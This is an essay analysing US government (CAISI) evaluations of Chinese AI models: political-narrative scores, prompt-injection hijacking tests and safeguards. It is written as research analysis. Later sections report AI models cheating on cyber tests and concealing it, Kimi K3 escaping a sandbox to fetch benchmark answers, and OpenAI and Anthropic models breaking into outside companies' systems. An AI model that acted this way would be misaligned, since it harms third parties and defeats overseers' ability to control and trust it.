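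Diplomacy is the least supported explanation. Washington had a motive to avoid offending Beijing, since the two governments were setting up talks on AI. Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* reported in October that Trump and Xi Jinping planned to meet in Shenzhen in mid-November. DHS also kept its order against DeepSeek from the public for about three months. But it published the order only weeks before the planned meeting, and The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of disregarding what the two leaders had agreed. If Washington had been trying to avoid offence, it would more likely have delayed the ban than a table of censorship scores.

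It is also possible that CAISI ran the test and found the results less striking than before. There is no direct evidence for this, but a private evaluation published on 12 October suggests that the newer models are not all alike. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes how the testing company Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. The testers used several languages, varied what they told each model about the user, and ran the models both as plain chatbots and as agents. Some of the Chinese models were willing to criticise Beijing. Asked whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and referred to documentation by the United Nations and others.

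Vals AI rates answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), but its ratings can't directly replace CAISI's score. Vals AI counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official narratives, describes the government positively by Western liberal standards or favours government authority. It could therefore rate a model as more pro-China for an accurate answer that reflects well on Beijing, while CAISI meant to count only inaccurate or misleading claims.

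## Does this bring alignment into security practice, or narrow it?

In 2025 CAISI brought one question from alignment research into government security testing by examining whose positions a model's answers favour. But it treated those positions as a danger only in Chinese models, and its published evaluations leave out most of the other behaviour that alignment researchers worry about. Observers could see this as a first step or as a distortion of alignment. Ordinary supply chain security or a wish to help American companies could also explain the whole programme without alignment.

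### The case for progress

A supporter of the tests could first point out that they differ from the rest of CAISI's work. The U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, which depend mainly on what a model can do. The test of party narratives measured what a model tends to say when asked a question, a kind of tendency that alignment researchers call a disposition. They study dispositions separately from capabilities because a model can become more capable without becoming more honest or careful.

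CAISI's hijacking test has a similar structure. Both tests check whether the model serves the user or another party that wants something different. In the hijacking test, that party is an attacker who has planted instructions in an email. In the narratives test, it is the Chinese Communist Party, which wants the user to believe its account of Tiananmen Square. Much of alignment research is about keeping a system working for the people it is meant to serve when someone else wants to use it for other ends.

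The method would also work outside China. An evaluator could list the misleading claims that a social media company makes about teenagers' mental health, ask the company's chatbot about the subject, and calculate the same score. Evaluators can run such a test on American models, since CAISI put GPT-5 on the same chart as the Chinese models in December 2025.

CAISI also has alignment expertise. According to Transformer, its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who previously led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. CAISI and UK AISI have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, so each can use the other's methods.

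At least one politician already counts political slant as part of safety. In his August letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote that the missing results on propaganda and censorship left "a critical gap" in assessing the safety of Chinese AI. But he asked for the test only on Chinese models, as the White House had. The case for progress rests largely on what CAISI could do with its method, since it has not yet used it to look for talking points other than China's.

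### The case that the tests narrow alignment

A critic could reply that agreement with a talking point is a property of text and does not show that a model has goals. A printed encyclopedia can repeat Beijing's account of Tibet, and it has no goals. Alignment researchers fear a system that pursues a goal its users did not choose, tries another method when the first one fails, and hides what it is doing.

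A tester looking for such a goal would have to vary the task. Suppose a user asks a model to translate an article about Tibet, then to write a program that saves copies of similar articles, and then to recommend some newspapers. If the model mistranslated the article, sabotaged the program, steered the user towards party newspapers and then denied it all, it would look as if it were working for Beijing. If it gave a slanted answer to a question about Tibet but did the other jobs properly, slanted training would be enough to explain its behavior. CAISI's political test used only questions, so its scores can't be used to distinguish between these two models.

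The critic is right about aims but defines alignment too narrowly. A user who asks what happened in 1989 wants the truth, and a model that has learned it but gives a false answer fails that user, whether or not the model has a goal of its own. Some Chinese models probably do this, since training a Qwen model on unrelated examples of honesty nearly tripled the number of censored facts it revealed.

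CAISI's score doesn't distinguish a model that withholds the truth from one that never learned it. CAISI could separate the two by first using one of those researchers' methods to find out what a model has learned, then counting the false answers that contradict it separately from the rest. If a model repeated 20 flagged claims and had learned that 12 of them were false, those 12 would be evidence of something close to deception, while the other eight might reflect ignorance.

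The critic can also object to how the government decides which models to test. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), a comment from the London foreign policy institute, argues that Washington and Beijing are preoccupied with who may have AI models and neglect what the models do. It criticizes proposed bans, threats of sanctions and voluntary approval schemes rather than CAISI's evaluations, but the criticism also applies to the political test, which the White House ordered only for models from China.

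Chatham House adds that where developers built a model "tells us little" about how to govern it. This goes too far for answers to political questions, since a developer that serves the Chinese public has to satisfy Chinese censors. The claim is more convincing for behaviour that no government has asked for, such as cheating on a test.

If officials get used to the narrower meaning of "alignment" as agreement with a rival's propaganda, they may take a score of zero as a sign that a model is well aligned. A model with that score could still lie to its user about whether it had finished a job.

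### Explanations that don't need alignment

A security officer could describe everything CAISI did in ordinary security terms. Hijacking resembles an old kind of attack in which someone hides commands in the data a program reads. A jailbreak gets past a control on what the public may obtain. A false answer about Taiwan is a loss of integrity, the security term for tampering with information. A model's origin matters to this officer because a government can compel a supplier to tamper with its product.

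The House Select Committee on the CCP described DeepSeek in much this way in 2025. One department has since used a supply chain law to exclude DeepSeek, and another has used the same law to exclude Anthropic.

This explanation works less well when there is no attacker and no hostile supplier. American models give more pro-Beijing answers in Chinese than in English, probably because of the web pages they learned from, and removing an untrustworthy supplier wouldn't fix that. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is an even harder case, because nobody had told the models to attack the company. Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI eventually blamed a systemic failure of alignment and security, so it evidently didn't think security alone explained what had gone wrong.

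The commercial explanation is that the evaluations mainly help American companies sell their models. Eric Hartford came close to saying this when he called the DeepSeek report a political hit piece. Chatham House writes that some American measures may help OpenAI and Anthropic "jockey for position" while doing very little to govern the technology.

The evaluations offer some support for this. CAISI noted that Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Download counts help show how many people a flaw could affect, but they are also useful commercial information. American developers have a lot to gain from restrictions on their rivals. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the government to consider limits on open models whose developers used unauthorised distillation.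 It also cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot AI's daily revenue rose severalfold after the company launched Kimi K3.

But the commercial explanation fits Lutnick's remarks about American dominance much better than it fits CAISI's results, many of which a sales campaign would have left out. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on most benchmarks. It judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, ahead of anything comparable from an American company, and found that no public attack could hijack it. CAISI also stopped publishing political scores, even though they were among the most embarrassing results for Chinese developers.

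### What did CAISI measure?

The table compares some common concerns in alignment research with the results in CAISI's five published evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI may have studied the concerns missing from these evaluations, either privately or in other technical work.

| Alignment concern | Published results on Chinese models |
|---|---|
| The model's answers favour a government's positions over accuracy | Party narrative scores for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in 2025; none in 2026 |
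| The model drops its user's task to serve an attacker | Hijacking results for DeepSeek's 2025 models and GLM-5.2 |
| The model helps its user harm other people | Safeguard results for DeepSeek's 2025 models, GLM-5.2 and, for cyberattacks only, Kimi K3 |
| A hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour | None, although backdoors are in CAISI's mandate |
| The model deceives people about what it has done or knows | None |
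| The model breaks the rules of a task in order to succeed | None |
| The model resists correction or shutdown | None |
| The model acts outside human control | How well it attacks a network when told to; nothing on whether it would do so unprompted |

CAISI published results only on behaviour that begins with a person or a government, such as a criminal with a jailbreak or a state with a censorship law, and none on harm that begins with the model. This pattern fits the supply chain explanation best, because security officers are trained to look for an adversary. It also supports the critic's view that CAISI narrowed alignment, though the narrowing may just reflect what a security agency already knew how to test.

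UK AISI is also a government security body, and it has published research on some of the missing subjects. It defines cheating as taking an action outside a task's scope, or against its rules, to reach a goal by a shortcut. Every model it checked for this in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often left it out of the reasoning they wrote before acting. Questioning a model and reading its reasoning are two of the easiest checks, but both can miss cheating, so developers will probably have to monitor its actions as well.

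The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the study covered five models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases. In June 2026 UK AISI also released RealityTest, a benchmark in five languages that measures whether AI systems disclose their identity when asked.

A model that cheats is pursuing the goal the tester gave it by means the tester has forbidden, so cheating doesn't prove that the model has a secret goal. But it is much better evidence about alignment than a slanted answer, because the tester can see what the model does when obeying a rule would keep it from succeeding. UK AISI also didn't need to name a foreign adversary to run the test.

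### Whom should a model serve?

CAISI's three kinds of test imply different priorities for a model. To pass the hijacking test, a model must obey its user and ignore instructions from strangers. To pass the safeguards test, it must disobey its user to protect other people. To do well on party narratives, it must put accuracy ahead of a government's preferred story. Each requirement is sensible, but the five evaluations contain no general account of whose interests should come first when they conflict.

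The lack of a general rule matters in ordinary cases. Suppose a company asks a model to compare cloud providers and the model quietly favours the one its developer runs. The company gets worse advice, but CAISI's tests wouldn't detect the bias because it involves no party narrative, planted instruction or harmful request. The problem could arise with Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemini, since both developers sell cloud services. A tester who began from the principle that a model should serve its user would check both models for this bias.

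The government's treatment of refusals suggests a different principle. CAISI marked GLM-5.2 down because it never refused to develop exploits, while the Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly because the company might train Claude to refuse military tasks. These decisions are consistent if a model should do whatever serves American security. That is a natural goal for American agencies, and it answers the alignment question of whose aims a model should serve. But Chinese regulators give the same kind of answer when they require models to protect China's national security, and a user in a third country has no particular reason to accept either.

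The supply chain explanation has an advantage here because it doesn't require a complete answer. A security officer only has to decide that a model must not serve an adversary. Anyone who wants to present the tests as progress on alignment needs to say more, because a model that doesn't serve an adversary may still fail to serve the people it should.

### Did the tests last?

A test changes security practice only if people keep using it. CAISI stopped reporting political scores after two evaluations, and it changed the questions between them, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. It could easily have kept them comparable by publishing a second score for Kimi K2 Thinking that used only the original questions and narrative flags.

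CAISI took more care with capability. Its GLM-5.2 assessment places 35 models on one scale using 15 benchmarks, including older ones that it didn't report for GLM-5.2 itself. Item response theory makes this possible, because models do not all have to take the same tests as long as there is enough overlap. CAISI could use the same mathematics for political answers. The probability that model *i* agrees with party claim *j* would be

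p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j),

where θ_i is now the model's tendency to agree with the party and δ_j is how strongly models in general resist that claim. New claims could then replace old ones without breaking the series, provided that CAISI put some claims to both old and new models. If the new claims were cruder than the old ones, so that models in general repeated fewer of them, the calculation would adjust for the difference, which a simple average doesn't do.

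The hijacking and safeguards tests have lasted better. CAISI left them out of the V4 Pro evaluation but brought them back ten weeks later for GLM-5.2. They may have been easier to defend inside the government than a list of misleading claims about Chinese history, because hijacking and misuse are familiar security problems with obvious victims.

No law protects any of this work. CAISI's tasks come from the Commerce Department's statement and the AI Action Plan, and a later administration could drop them. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the work legal protection. Transformer describes a more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, that would authorise $100 million for CAISI, which has about $15 million this year. Neither bill would necessarily bring back the political test, because even with a larger budget, officials could still choose what to publish.

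CAISI published scores from its political test only in September and December 2025. That short period is the best evidence against the case for progress. It also makes the critic's fear less urgent, because it was probably too brief to change what the rest of the government means by alignment.

### Would the same behaviour count in an American model?

In the summer of 2026, US and Chinese models both got out of test environments, which makes it possible to compare how people described the same kind of behaviour.

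Frontier Security, an American company, was testing Kimi K3's defensive cyber skills in an environment meant to keep the model off the internet, but a gap in the set-up let it online. According to Business Standard, Kimi K3 looked up the benchmark's answers and used them. It did not break into anyone else's systems. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) describes the environment as the British government's, but Business Standard reports in more detail that Frontier Security ran the test itself, using benchmark software from UK AISI.

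The American incidents did more damage. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face during an internal cyber skills test. Chatham House reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, reached a machine with internet access and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic then found that some of its models had broken into three companies' systems. Business Standard traces the American escapes to misconfigured test environments, but a misconfiguration can't fully explain the OpenAI case if its models had to exploit an unknown flaw to get out.

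Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, called Kimi K3's behaviour "specification gaming", an AI research term for satisfying the letter of a goal in a way its author didn't intend. Chatham House thought the OpenAI case looked like misalignment too, and by its early account the models had stolen the answers to their test. If so, the Chinese and American models had the same kind of fault, and the American ones went further in acting on it.

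OpenAI first described the attack quite differently, as an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that many observers saw this description as an attempt to blame the AI for decisions by OpenAI's executives and engineers. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyber tasks, which explains why they were willing to attack something but not why they chose a real company.

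American officials also used different language for the two countries' models. Khanna listed the Kimi K3 escape among "security vulnerabilities" and asked how the Commerce Department would stop future Chinese releases from causing similar incidents. He did not mention the OpenAI or Anthropic attacks. After OpenAI's disclosure, a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. The Korea Times' *Trump's tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans, Democrats* (2026) reports that Trump said he was looking at controls on AI.

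By September, the American incidents had become part of an argument about China. Johnson (2026) reports in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* that Trump and his officials responded to the series of hacks by citing fears of Chinese dominance as a reason for fewer rules.

This is some evidence of a double standard, but it is limited. Khanna is a Democrat on a committee about China, so his letter doesn't show what the administration thought of Kimi K3 or what he thought of OpenAI. Some American politicians did treat the domestic incidents as a security matter. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, said the government had regulated AI too weakly given its threat to national security. Two Democrats in Congress, Ron Wyden and Gregorio Casar, also criticised the administration's response.

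Kimi K3 is also a fair cause for worry, even though it did less harm. Anyone could download the version tested, whereas the American models were either unreleased or had safeguards that their developers had deliberately lowered. Kimi K3's behaviour is therefore a better guide to what ordinary users might encounter. But this concern is about release and safeguards, so it would apply equally to an American open-weight model.

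None of CAISI's published tests would have predicted these escapes. In July, UK AISI and CAISI measured how well Kimi K3 could attack a simulated network when told to. Their page on the evaluation, which they updated on 12 August, five days after the press reported the escape, still covers only cyber capability and safeguards. Testing a finished American model before release would not have helped Hugging Face either. As Chatham House points out, the attack took place inside OpenAI's private research environment, before the government's voluntary review would have begun.

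Better tests carry their own risks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, on 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. Agents being tested had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. UK AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do.

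A safer comparison would test Chinese and American models, with the same instructions and safeguards, on an isolated copy of the internet that includes a tempting way to cheat. If one model cheats 14% of the time, as GPT-5.4 did, and another cheats twice as often, about 130 independent runs of each would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. CAISI is in a good position to run this comparison because it can download the Chinese models' weights and has testing agreements with the main American developers.
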